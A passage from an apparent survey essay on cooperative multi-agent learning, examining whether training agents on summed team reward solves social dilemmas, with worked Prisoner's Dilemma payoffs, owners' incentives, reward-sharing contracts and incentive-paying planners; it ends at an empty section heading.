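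A single owner can therefore reasonably ignore the second and fourth criteria, which apply to an agent that represents one party and meets strangers. They also require a game that lasts long enough for one player to respond to the other's moves. In a single round with simultaneous moves, an agent cannot base its cooperation on what its partner has just done, and tit-for-tat would lose to a defector like any other cooperator.

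Binmore could say that tit-for-tat does not solve his Prisoner's Dilemma either, because he treats repeated play, which he uses to explain human cooperation, as a different game. Unlike team reward, though, tit-for-tat does not require the designer to change the agents' payoffs. It relies on the length of the interaction, which is already part of the environment in a game like Coins.

### Coordination failure among agents with a common goal

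Even if the critics are right that summing replaces the game, the new game may still be difficult. A team-trained pair can get stuck at mutual defection, as in the earlier example with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0. This can also happen when the temptation payoff is 4, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

| Row's move | Column's move | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Sum |
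|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If both agents defect, one that switches to cooperation alone lowers the total from 4 to 3, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. The agents no longer have a conflict of interest, but they can still end up with the outcome the designer wanted to avoid.

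Moral philosophers know this problem from utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most good overall. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan considers two people who can each press a button. The result is worth 10 if both press, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither presses, each has done the best thing given what the other did, so both have followed the utilitarian rule, but they have produced 4 less than they could have. Regan concludes that, as well as doing what is best given the others' behaviour, people should find out who else is willing to cooperate and play their part in the best plan available to that group.

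Training both agents as one "super-agent" has a similar effect, but it helps less if there are several equally good plans and the agents come from separate training runs. Lerer and Peysakhovich exclude this case by assuming that cooperative policies are interchangeable, meaning that the players can follow their halves of different cooperative plans and still cooperate successfully. They note that if this assumption is false, the players have a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem.

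How serious is the problem in the two-player game? If an agent believes that its partner will cooperate with probability p, it expects 6p + 3(1 − p) from cooperating and 3p + 4(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperation is at least as good once p reaches 1/4. With T, R, P and S for the temptation, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperator's payoffs, the threshold is

p* = (2P − T − S) / (2R + 2P − 2T − 2S)

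in any Prisoner's Dilemma where 2P exceeds T + S. Because R is larger than P, this is always below 1/2. Two agents that begin by choosing at random will therefore lean towards cooperation, so the bad equilibrium is a modest danger for a pair. It can be much more serious in a group. If a project succeeds only when all five members contribute, and each of the other four contributes with probability 1/2, a member's own contribution matters only one time in sixteen. This is consistent with the poor coordination that Peysakhovich and Lerer found in their lowest-effort game.

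When rewards are summed in a symmetric two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the comparison between 2P and T + S also determines how a team-trained agent should treat a defector. If 2P is larger, as in the game above (4 against 3), mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The agent does best for the team by defecting in return, which also gives it an original payoff of 2 instead of −1. If T + S is larger, as in the earlier game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, but the agent's best move against a defector is to cooperate and accept the worst payoff. Even in the first game, defecting in return protects the agent only if it recognises a defector, and an agent that has only ever trained with cooperators may not.

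### Altruists with dilemmas of their own

Summing can also create a coordination problem where selfish players had none. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, describes a game with two moves, C and D, in which both players get $9 if they choose the same move. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $10 and the other gets nothing. A selfish player always does better with C, so two selfish players reliably get $9 each. Players who give equal weight to both payoffs care only about the total, which is $18 if their moves match and $10 if they don't. They have no reason to prefer matching on C to matching on D, so they may guess differently and lose $8 in total. Concern for others can therefore lower total welfare, although the players could avoid the loss by talking beforehand or sharing a habit of choosing C.

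Tilley mainly asks whether altruism prevents Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two players who want only to maximise their combined money cannot face one, because a Prisoner's Dilemma requires players to rank the outcomes differently and these two always rank them alike. But they can face one if the weights they give to their own and each other's money become slightly unequal.

In Tilley's example, each player in effect chooses whether to keep or give. If both keep, they get $20 each. If one keeps and the other gives, the keeper gets $40 and the giver nothing. If both give, some of the money is lost and they get $19 each. Selfish players both keep. But if each player puts a weight of 0.45 on their own money and 0.55 on the other's, giving is better whatever the other player does. Against a keeper, giving is worth 0.55 × 40 = 22 and keeping is worth 20. Against a giver, giving is worth 19 and keeping is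 worth 0.45 × 40 = 18. So both players give and get $19 each, though both would have preferred the outcome where they each keep and get $20. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which giving is the equivalent of defecting. It arises at any weight above 0.525 on the other player's money, including complete selflessness.

Tilley concludes that even intense altruism does not necessarily rule out Prisoner's Dilemmas, but that it does when both players weigh the two payoffs equally. Since few people are altruistic in exactly that way, he expects plenty of Prisoner's Dilemmas to remain in the real world.

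For artificial agents, the fragility depends on the game. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is the dominant strategy for any agent that puts a weight of more than 0.4 on its partner's payoff, so small departures from equal weights do no harm. Tilley chose his numbers so that small departures would do harm. A designer who trains both agents can also set the weights equal, which no one can do for a pair of people. Two designers who train their agents separately would have to agree on the weights first.

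## Why team reward cannot be imposed on agents with different owners

Designers who train their agents separately often work for different owners. A retailer's purchasing agent may negotiate with a supplier's sales agent, and two families' self-driving cars may compete for the same parking space. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues expect that machine agents will often act for particular people. They want researchers to study both games of pure common interest and mixed-motive games, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise.

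A single owner can train every agent on their total payoff because the owner has authority over every agent's reward, can observe every agent's payoff, and gains when the total rises. When the agents have different owners, there may be no one with authority over every reward or able to observe every payoff, and each owner may gain by not sharing reward.

### Authority and information

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, rule out central training on a global reward for large populations of agents with different goals, because it does not scale easily and "may not be adopted by self-interested parties". An outside planner could require such training, but owners who meet as equals have no such planner.

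Even owners willing to adopt a team reward would have to supply the payoffs to be summed. Both scores are visible in Coins, but a company's payoff depends on its costs and margins, which it has good reason to hide from a competitor. Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* that nobody can optimise the total if agents keep their preferences private. They add that an attacker could learn something about those preferences just from the amounts agents share. Even an honest owner may not have exact payoffs to report. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that specifying a utility function exactly can be hard or even impossible.

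*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) reduces the information that agents need. Each agent sees how well nearby agents are doing and passes on its estimates of the others. Agents with this local information performed about as well as agents that could see everyone's rewards. But the same researchers programmed all the agents, so every report was honest. An owner may have a reason to lie if its report affects how other agents treat its agent.

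### The owners' game

Suppose, though, that owners could see each other's payoffs and were free to adopt team reward. Each owner chooses either team reward or own reward as its agent's objective, and the agents then play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In this game, an agent trained on team reward always cooperates, and an agent trained on its own reward always defects.

| Row's owner picks | Column's owner picks | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
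|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Team reward | 3 | 3 |
| Team reward | Own reward | 0 | 5 |
| Own reward | Team reward | 5 | 0 |
| Own reward | Own reward | 1 | 1 |

The owners now face the same Prisoner's Dilemma that their agents faced, except that they choose objectives for their agents rather than moves. Whatever the other owner picks, each owner gets more by choosing own reward over team reward, so both choose it and get 1 each.

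A larger population has the same problem. If agents meet at random and more than a third of owners choose team reward, those owners do better than they would if nobody chose it, but each of them could still gain by switching to own reward.

### The Sharer's Dilemma

Belzner and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where agents could give away part of their reward. Each agent i chooses an action and a share sᵢ, and the others split that share equally. With n agents, agent i ends up with

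uᵢ = rᵢ − sᵢ + (the sum of the other agents' shares) / (n − 1),

where rᵢ is its original payoff.

In one of the two test markets, each agent chooses an amount aᵢ to produce, and its original payoff is aᵢ divided by a power of total production, with an exponent between 2 and 4. The agents' combined payoff shrinks as total production grows, so the group does best when everyone produces little. But a single agent gains by producing more until its share of the total reaches between a quarter and a half, depending on the exponent, and few agents reach that share in a group of ten or more. In the other market, agents turn energy into goods, and the price falls as output rises.

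The researchers ran both markets with 10, 50 and 100 agents and varied how many could share. The group's total payoff rose as more agents shared, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. Within a mixed group, however, the agents that did not share earned more than those that did.

This is weaker than showing that each owner gains by not sharing. It compares the average sharer with the average non-sharer in one group, but an owner needs to know what its own agent would earn after switching, when the rest of the group may also behave differently. Belzner and colleagues acknowledge that a defecting agent may end up with less than if it had shared, and that the choice has no rational answer.

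It is also unclear why their agents share at all. If the other agents' choices stay fixed, an agent loses every unit it gives away. Belzner and colleagues describe the sharing as emergent, but their algorithm keeps some random variation in every agent's choices and sets negative shares to zero, so some sharing would continue even if every agent were learning to stop. The agents also have no memory, so they cannot refuse to share with those that gave nothing before.

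### When owners can see each other's objectives

In the owners' game, Column's agent acts the same way whatever objective Row's owner picks, because payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give each type of agent a dominant move. In other games, an agent's best move depends on its partner's objective, so an owner can change the partner's behaviour by giving its own agent a different objective. This works only if the partner can see that objective and the owner can't secretly change it afterwards.

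In *Selfishness vs Altruism vs Balance*, Dubey and Tauman (2017) consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player first picks a program to play for them. The program can be selfish, altruistic (maximising only the other player's payoff) or balanced (maximising the average of the two payoffs, which amounts to team reward). Each player gets −3 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets −1 and the cooperator gets −12.

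| Row's program | Against selfish | Against altruistic | Against balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Altruistic | −12 | −3 | −3 |
| Balanced | −5 | −3 | −3 |

A balanced program defects against a selfish one here, because a lone cooperator would lower the total from −10 to −13. It never does worse than an altruistic program, so no one has a reason to pick altruism. Once altruism is ruled out, a balanced program does as well as a selfish one against a selfish partner and better against a balanced partner. Dubey and Tauman conclude that two balanced programs are the more stable choice, although two selfish programs are also an equilibrium.

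The result holds only if two defectors earn more in total than a defector and a cooperator. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they earn less (2 rather than 5), so a balanced agent cooperates even with a defector, and the balanced agent's owner gets 0. Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, therefore, whether an owner can safely choose team reward depends on the payoffs. Dubey and Tauman also assume that two balanced agents will settle on cooperation, but mutual defection is an equilibrium for that pair too.

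### Concern for others as a commitment

Economists have studied a related question about people: if people act on their preferences but succeed or fail by their original payoffs, which preferences spread? Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the answer depends on how one person's effort affects the value of another's. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, set out the game in formulas. Two players choose efforts a₁ and a₂, and the first earns

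a₁(k·a₂ + m − a₁),

with the same formula for the second. If k is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive.

Each player maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's, so w = 0 is own reward and w = 1 is team reward. Both players know both weights and play the resulting equilibrium. With m = 6 and k = 1/2, an agent's best effort is 3 + (1 + w)/4 times its partner's effort, which gives these payoffs:

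| Row's weight on Column | Column's weight on Row | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 16.07 | 16.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 15.43 | 18.37 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 16.88 | 16.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

Row's owner gains slightly by giving its agent some concern for Column, even if Column's agent is selfish. The caring agent works harder, which makes Column's effort more productive, so Column also works harder and Row benefits. But under full team reward, Row's extra effort lowers its own payoff by more than Column's response raises it. DiGiovanni and colleagues report that the only evolutionarily stable weight on this concern is k/(2 − k), which is 1/3 here, so if both owners choose it, neither gains by changing.

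If both owners use full team reward, each gets 18, but either could then switch to own reward and get 18.37, leaving the other with 15.43. If both use own reward, each gets 16. Owners who can pick only team reward or own reward are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma again. When objectives are visible, owners in this game have reason to give their agents some concern for others, but less than team reward requires.

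If k is negative, so that each player's effort harms the other, the stable weight is also negative, and each player is willing to give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's. With k = −1, the stable weight is −1/3 and each player gets 3.375, whereas two selfish players would each get 4. Visible objectives can therefore leave both owners worse off.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also question this model's assumption that players always respond rationally to what they know of each other's preferences. If a player can instead commit to one action whatever the other wants, the caring weight is no longer the only stable strategy. DiGiovanni and colleagues then add a penalty for complexity. In a single game, this favours a simple rule that always plays the selfish equilibrium. Across many different games, however, using a separate rule for each one incurs a large penalty, and a general concern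 for others can be stable again.

### Hidden and false objectives

An owner could announce team reward and secretly train its agent on its own payoff. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows why this secrecy matters, using a model in which randomly matched players see each other's preferences always, sometimes or never. Only efficient outcomes can be stable when preferences are visible, but when they are hidden, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

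Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and everyone in a population always defects, earning 1 per game. A few newcomers who can recognise one another will spread if they cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, because they earn 3 with each other and 1 against the old population. Game theorists call this a "secret handshake". A newcomer that cooperated with everyone would earn 0 against the old population and die out. The ability to recognise other agents therefore favours those that cooperate selectively.

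Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences perfectly can upset an inefficient equilibrium. But *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that almost uninformative evidence does not have this effect, however often players receive it, so an equilibrium of mutual defection can survive. If the same holds for owners, an occasional reliable inspection of another company's agent would be more useful than constant assurances about it. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that players often have an incentive to send false signals about their preferences.

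### Contracts and programs

Owners need not use only weighted sums of payoffs. In what economists call strategic delegation, an owner hires an agent and gives it incentives that will influence how others act. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when owners sign contracts with their agents and everyone knows the terms, every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no owner or agent would gain at any stage by changing its own plan. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is Pareto-optimal, so owners with the right contracts could reach it while caring only about their own payoffs.

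Which contract the owners choose matters more than whether they delegate. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* looks at two firms that choose how much to produce and can revise their managers' contracts before the terms become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, but many more equilibria become possible. One of them maximizes joint profit, but the owners still have to coordinate on it. A contract commits a firm only if the firm cannot secretly revise it after the other firm has seen it.

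Software can make the conditions in a contract very precise. Suppose each owner submits a program that can read the other owner's program before choosing a move, and one owner's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both owners submit this program, each gets 3. An owner who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It works in a single round and does not require the agents to care about each other.

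Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so program equilibrium makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A test for identical text can fail when two programs do the same thing but differ by a space. Language models that read each other's code might instead judge what a program does. The owners still need assurance that the program they read is the one that will run. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware and cryptography may help with such commitment problems.

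### Units and weights

Even if owners could observe and enforce each other's objectives, they would still have to decide which numbers to add up. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if Column's owner recorded Column's payoffs in a unit one third as large, they would become 15, 9, 3 and 0 without any change in Column's preferences.

| Row's move | Column's move | Original sum | Sum with Column's new unit |
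|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 6 | 12 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 5 | 15 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 4 |

The total is now highest when Column defects and Row cooperates, so agents trained on the new sum would learn to let Column exploit Row. Mutual cooperation gives the highest sum only if Column's payoffs are multiplied by a number between 2/3 and 3/2. An owner who can pick its own unit therefore has a reason to exaggerate its payoffs. Measuring payoffs in dollars would prevent this, but the owners would still have to agree on whether a dollar counts as much for a large company as for a poor household.

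*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) explains that summing payoffs assumes one person's gains can be compared with another's, and that people who doubt this prefer rules whose result does not depend on the units used to measure payoffs. One such rule, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the outcome with the largest product of the owners' gains over what each would get if negotiations failed (their disagreement values). If failure means mutual defection, mutual cooperation is the only one of the four outcomes where both owners gain, so the rule selects it whatever unit Column uses.

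Owners may still disagree about how to combine their payoffs. Suppose one plan gives two owners 10 and 2, another gives them 5 each, and each gets 1 without an agreement. Adding the payoffs favours the unequal plan by 12 to 10, while multiplying the owners' gains over no agreement favours the equal plan by 16 to 9. An owner who expects the 10 will prefer adding, and its partner will prefer multiplying.

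Unequal rewards also caused a problem in Demir and colleagues' experiments. In their version of Coins, one agent earns 0.5 for any coin and the other earns 1.5. An agent loses twice its own reward per coin when the other takes one of its coins, so the low-reward agent loses 1 and the high-reward agent loses 3. When the high-reward agent takes one of the low-reward agent's coins, the total rises by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, the same as if the low-reward agent had collected it. Training on the raw sum would give the high-reward agent no reason to leave those coins to the low-reward agent. If the designer first divides each agent's payoffs by its reward per coin, taking the other agent's coin always lowers the total by 1.

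Demir and colleagues tested methods that reward equality instead of training agents on the sum of their rewards. In their version of Harvest, ten agents pick apples that grow back only if some remain nearby, and any agent can use a beam to remove another from the game for 25 steps. Half the agents earn three times as much per apple as the rest. When agents received a penalty for earning more or less than others, the low-reward agents stopped moving. Under a related method, the low-reward agents seemed to aim their beams at the high-reward ones, since this narrowed the gap in earnings.

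The researchers then rescaled each agent's reward against the range of its own past rewards, gave agents different weights and limited them to local information. Agents cooperated more, and the hostility between the two groups disappeared. However, the main comparison combines all three changes, so it does not isolate the effect of rescaling. Someone also had to choose the weights. Demir and colleagues want advantaged agents to meet a higher standard of concern for others, much as high earners pay more tax, but the owner of an advantaged agent may not agree. Scaling each owner's outcomes from worst to best has a similar difficulty, because it can count one owner's bankruptcy the same as another's minor inconvenience.

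Dubey and Tauman acknowledge that their balanced programs require players' payoffs to be comparable, which they think is reasonable because people can imagine themselves in each other's position. That helps two people judge a fair division between themselves, but rival companies may each call a different division fair.

### Agents built on the same model

Defenders of team reward can reply that agents with different owners may still have the same designer, since many companies build their agents on models from a few developers. A developer could give every copy of its model the same concern for the other side, so no one would need authority over all the owners. If customers can instruct the model but not retrain it, they will find that concern hard to remove, and two agents that run on the same model will have good evidence about each other's disposition.

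This reply weakens the objection about authority, but customers still control a great deal. They can tell an agent to get the lowest possible price, train it further if the developer allows this, or move to another developer. Developers also compete for customers, so they may face the owners' game themselves. If one developer's agents cooperate with everyone and another's exploit them, customers have a reason to switch to the second. A developer with most of the market would have less to fear from this, because most encounters would be between copies of its own model.

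Giving agents a common disposition also leaves open how much each customer's interests should count. An agent that cares equally about a buyer and a seller has to guess what the deal is worth to each of them, and both have a reason to mislead it.

A shared reward can also harm people whose interests it leaves out. If two rival firms' agents maximise the firms' joint profit, they may cut production and raise prices, at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues warn that people who become better at cooperating can use that ability to exclude others. A developer that trained its models to care about every party to a negotiation would have to decide whether they should also care about people outside it.

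### What owners would accept

In the driving example from Sourbut and colleagues, the two cars get a higher total by splitting up than by both taking the motorway. But a car's owner would not accept the beachfront on a single trip, because it yields 2 and refusing would yield 3. If the cars take turns, each averages 4, and both owners have a reason to agree. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a navigation app could arrange something similar for large numbers of drivers while keeping each one willing to take part.

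Dubey and Tauman prove a general result of this kind. Suppose two players will face a range of games and are equally likely to be in either role. If both use balanced programs and always pick the outcome with the highest total, each gets half of that total on average. No other way of playing that treats the roles symmetrically gives them more, and selfish equilibria give them less if self-interest conflicts with the total in at least one of the games. An owner who does not yet know which side of a deal its agent will be on therefore has a selfish reason to accept team reward for everyone. But once a car is on its way to the beachfront, its owner would gain by switching it to the motorway, so the agreement must be binding.

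Owners who always occupy the same role have less reason to agree. A company that only buys will not expect to make up today's loss by selling tomorrow, so it may want payment for its concessions, which contracts to share reward can provide. Participants in McKee and colleagues' experiments chose an agent to play with rather than one to play for them, so their reported preferences do not show whether owners would agree. Someone who likes a partner that leaves their coins alone may still not want an agent that gives up coins on their behalf.

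Owners would also want protection against a partner that agrees to cooperate and then defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an owner can guarantee itself 1 per round by deploying an agent that always defects. A team-trained agent may get less than that. An agent that stops cooperating after its partner defects loses only a little in a long game. Conditional cooperation should therefore be easier for owners to accept than unconditional team reward, provided their agents can recognise when a partner defects.

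## Sharing reward by agreement or through an outside planner

An owner who would refuse to train its agent on team reward may still sign an agreement that leaves the owner better off than if everyone defected. The villagers who share a forest could each promise part of their timber to the others. A villager who cuts too many trees then keeps only some of the proceeds, and one who holds back gets a share of everyone's later harvests. Laws can work similarly. A fine for dumping waste in a river changes what a factory gains by dumping, and most people would count that as a solution.

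A middle position in the dispute over team reward is that changing the game is legitimate if the players consent or if an institution makes the change openly. Unlike team reward, a contract actually transfers points between agents, so even an agent that maximizes only its own payoff can have a reason to cooperate, and a cooperator can be compensated if its partner defects.

### How much reward the players have to share

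Willis and colleagues calculate how much sharing a dilemma requires. Each player keeps a fraction s of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others, so player i ends up with

s·rᵢ + (1 − s) × (the average of the other players' payoffs),

where rᵢ is its original payoff. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s that still makes cooperation the dominant strategy for everyone.

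Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 each keep a share s of their own reward and give the rest to the other. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.6. If Column defects, Row gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.8. Both conditions must hold, so the self-interest level is 0.6. At exactly 0.6, Row is indifferent when Column cooperates, so in practice the players must keep slightly less.

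| Row's move | Column's move | Row's payoff without sharing | If each keeps 0.6 | If each keeps 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full team reward corresponds to s = 0.5, where both players get the mean, so this dilemma needs less sharing than full team reward provides. Sharing also raises a lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to at least 2.

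Under full team reward, each of n players keeps 1/n of its own reward. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, a cooperator gives the other players 3 in total, split equally, and a defector gains 1 for itself. If each player keeps a share s of its own reward and the others split the rest equally, a cooperator gets back 3(1 − s)/(n − 1) and a defector keeps s. A player therefore does better by cooperating if s is below 3/(n + 2), which is 3/4 for two players, 1/4 for ten and about 0.03 for a hundred.

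Large groups can need far smaller transfers if agents share reward only with those whose actions affect them, rather than through a common pool. If each cooperator instead gives its 3 to a single neighbour, only that neighbour has to share with it. Everyone can then keep almost 3/4 of their payoff, however large the group is.

### Estimates for three learned games

These calculations require a payoff for every combination of moves, which is impractical in a game like Clean Up. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the level by training agents on three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games. In Commons Harvest, as in Demir and colleagues' Harvest, apples grow back only if some remain nearby. Their version of Clean Up has seven agents instead of five. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives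 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points split among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 points split among everyone else.

The researchers first trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding others until the game was full. They then lowered s in steps, training for another 9,000 episodes at each step, and did this in five runs. Starting from selfish policies made the test harder because agents had to abandon behavior that had worked for them. The estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any s.

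| Game | Agents | Estimated self-interest level | Share kept under team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | 0.20 |

In Commons Harvest, the average total rose from 295 to 540 when the share of its own reward that each agent kept, s, fell from 0.33 to 0.29. At s = 0.29, an agent still values its own apple 2.5 times as much as any one co-player's. In Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was the share transferred to it from the others' harvest.

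The boundaries are approximate. In Clean Up, the total at s = 0.29 counted as significantly lower than the best total because its p-value was 0.06 and the researchers used a cutoff of 0.1. The more common cutoff of 0.05 would have moved the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.33. The best total is also only the highest that these agents learned to reach. In Commons Harvest, for example, seven cooperating agents together earned less than one agent had earned alone.

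In a further test, Willis and colleagues trained groups that had no selfish habits to unlearn. In both dilemmas, agents that kept their estimated self-interest level did better than agents on full team reward. They suggest that a larger individual reward makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions produced reward.

Sharing reward did not help in Externality Mushrooms. Eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, and the eater later benefits when others eat those, so even a selfish agent does better by choosing green. Agents trained from scratch in the full group mostly failed to learn this and ate red mushrooms. Poor results from training agents on their own reward can therefore come from a failure to learn rather than a conflict of interest.

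### Contracts that agents accept before play

Agents can also agree on payments for particular actions. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a stage before the game in which one agent proposes a payment rule, which takes effect only if all the others vote to accept it. In the paper's example, a defector pays a cooperator a fine of 1.5.

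In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 0, two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each and a lone cooperator gets −3. Suppose a lone defector must pay the cooperator a fine of 1.5. A player facing a cooperator then gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting, and a player facing a defector gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is now dominant, and nobody pays the fine as long as both cooperate. In the 5-3-1-0 game, the fine has to exceed 2, because a fine of 1.5 would leave a lone defector with 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

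Their theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises the total payoff. This is stronger than showing that cooperation is possible, because it rules out equilibria in which agents continue to defect. It requires that:

- all agents can observe the full state of the game;
- the available contracts include suitable payments for every situation that matters;
- a single agent makes the proposal;
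- all the others must accept before it takes effect;
- no one can break the contract afterwards.

The contract resembles a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An agent that refuses gets what it would have earned without a contract, so it will accept any contract that gives it at least as much. The proposer keeps the rest, so it does best with the contract that produces the largest total reward.

This also means that the proposer takes all the gains. In the 5-3-1-0 game, Row could propose that Column pay it 2 when both cooperate and that a lone defector pay the other player 5. Cooperation is dominant for both under this contract, so Row ends up with 5 and Column with 1. Column would also get 1 from mutual defection, so it gains nothing from the contract but could not do better by refusing it. The guarantee can also fail if two agents make proposals.

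Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents. They report that standard learning algorithms reached socially optimal behaviour with contracts, in simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Researchers have also begun testing language models that propose and vote on payment contracts, as in *CoopEval* (2026).

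The condition that nobody can break a contract matters in practice. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Agents cooperated when the researchers forced them to split their rewards equally. They learned to defect when each agent could choose at every step whether to share, and sharing happened only if both chose it. An agent could defect and refuse to share in the same step.

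Cooperation returned when the agents could trade lasting shares in each other's rewards. Both had to agree to a trade, so neither could take its shares back alone. The agents learned slowly and drifted towards defection first. With trades of 10%, cooperation seemed to last if each agent held about 40% of its own reward and 60% of the other's. Under Willis and colleagues' formula, each could have kept up to two thirds of its own reward.

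### A planner that pays learners to cooperate

If owners cannot agree on a contract, an outside institution might change their incentives. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) trains a planner to do this. The planner watches two learners play and adds to or subtracts from each one's payoff. It aims to raise the total of their original payoffs, minus a small penalty for the incentives it uses.

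The planner has to anticipate how the learners will respond. Each learner adjusts one number, θ, that sets how often it cooperates, in whichever direction increases its reward. If V is the total original payoff and the next learning step changes the two numbers by Δθ₁ and Δθ₂, then V changes by approximately

Δθ₁ · ∂V/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V/∂θ₂.

The planner cannot change V directly, but its payments affect Δθ₁ and Δθ₂. It therefore adjusts the payments so that both learners change in ways that raise the total.

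A planner with no limit on the reward it could hand out could recreate team reward by giving every agent the sum of the other agents' payoffs. In the 5-3-1-0 game, it would have to add 6 per round once both agents cooperated, as much as they earn from the game itself. Baumann and colleagues' planner found a method that needed less reward. It rewarded cooperation while cooperation was rare, then switched to penalising defection once defection was rare, and the amount it had to give or take away fell towards zero.

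The researchers also tested a planner that could only move reward from one agent to the other. Mutual cooperation reached 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 98.7% for the unrestricted planner. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation under the restricted planner averaged only 69.2% and varied greatly between runs. Two hunters who both take the safe option earn the same amount, and a planner that can only redistribute reward cannot reduce what both of them earn.

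### What happens when the planner leaves

After 4,000 episodes, Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the agents keep learning for another 4,000. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, they tested Chicken, where each player does best by defecting alone but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation at the end of each phase, averaged over ten runs.

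| Game | Without a planner | With the planner | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Stopping the planner's payments is a useful test of whether they solved a dilemma or only suspended it. They solved the Stag Hunt, because once both agents hunted the stag, neither had a reason to stop. They only suspended the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each agent could again gain by defecting once the payments ended. The result for Chicken varied widely between runs. A lone defector gains in that game too, so the 53.8% may partly reflect agents that were still changing their behaviour.

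The same reasoning applies to team reward. If agents are trained on team reward and then learn from their own payoffs, cooperation can last in a Stag Hunt but not in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that stop learning before deployment may keep cooperating, but only because they can no longer learn to defect.

However, these learners were bound to fail the test in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they had no memory of earlier rounds. They could not punish a partner for defecting, so nothing could replace the planner's penalties. Agents capable of conditional cooperation might keep cooperating after a planner leaves.

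An intervention that fails the test can still be useful, just as a law can be useful even if people would stop obeying it after its repeal. If an institution is permanent and costs little to run, owners may be content to keep the dilemma suspended. They then need to know who runs the institution and whether it will still be there when their agents need it.

### Enforcement and hidden rewards

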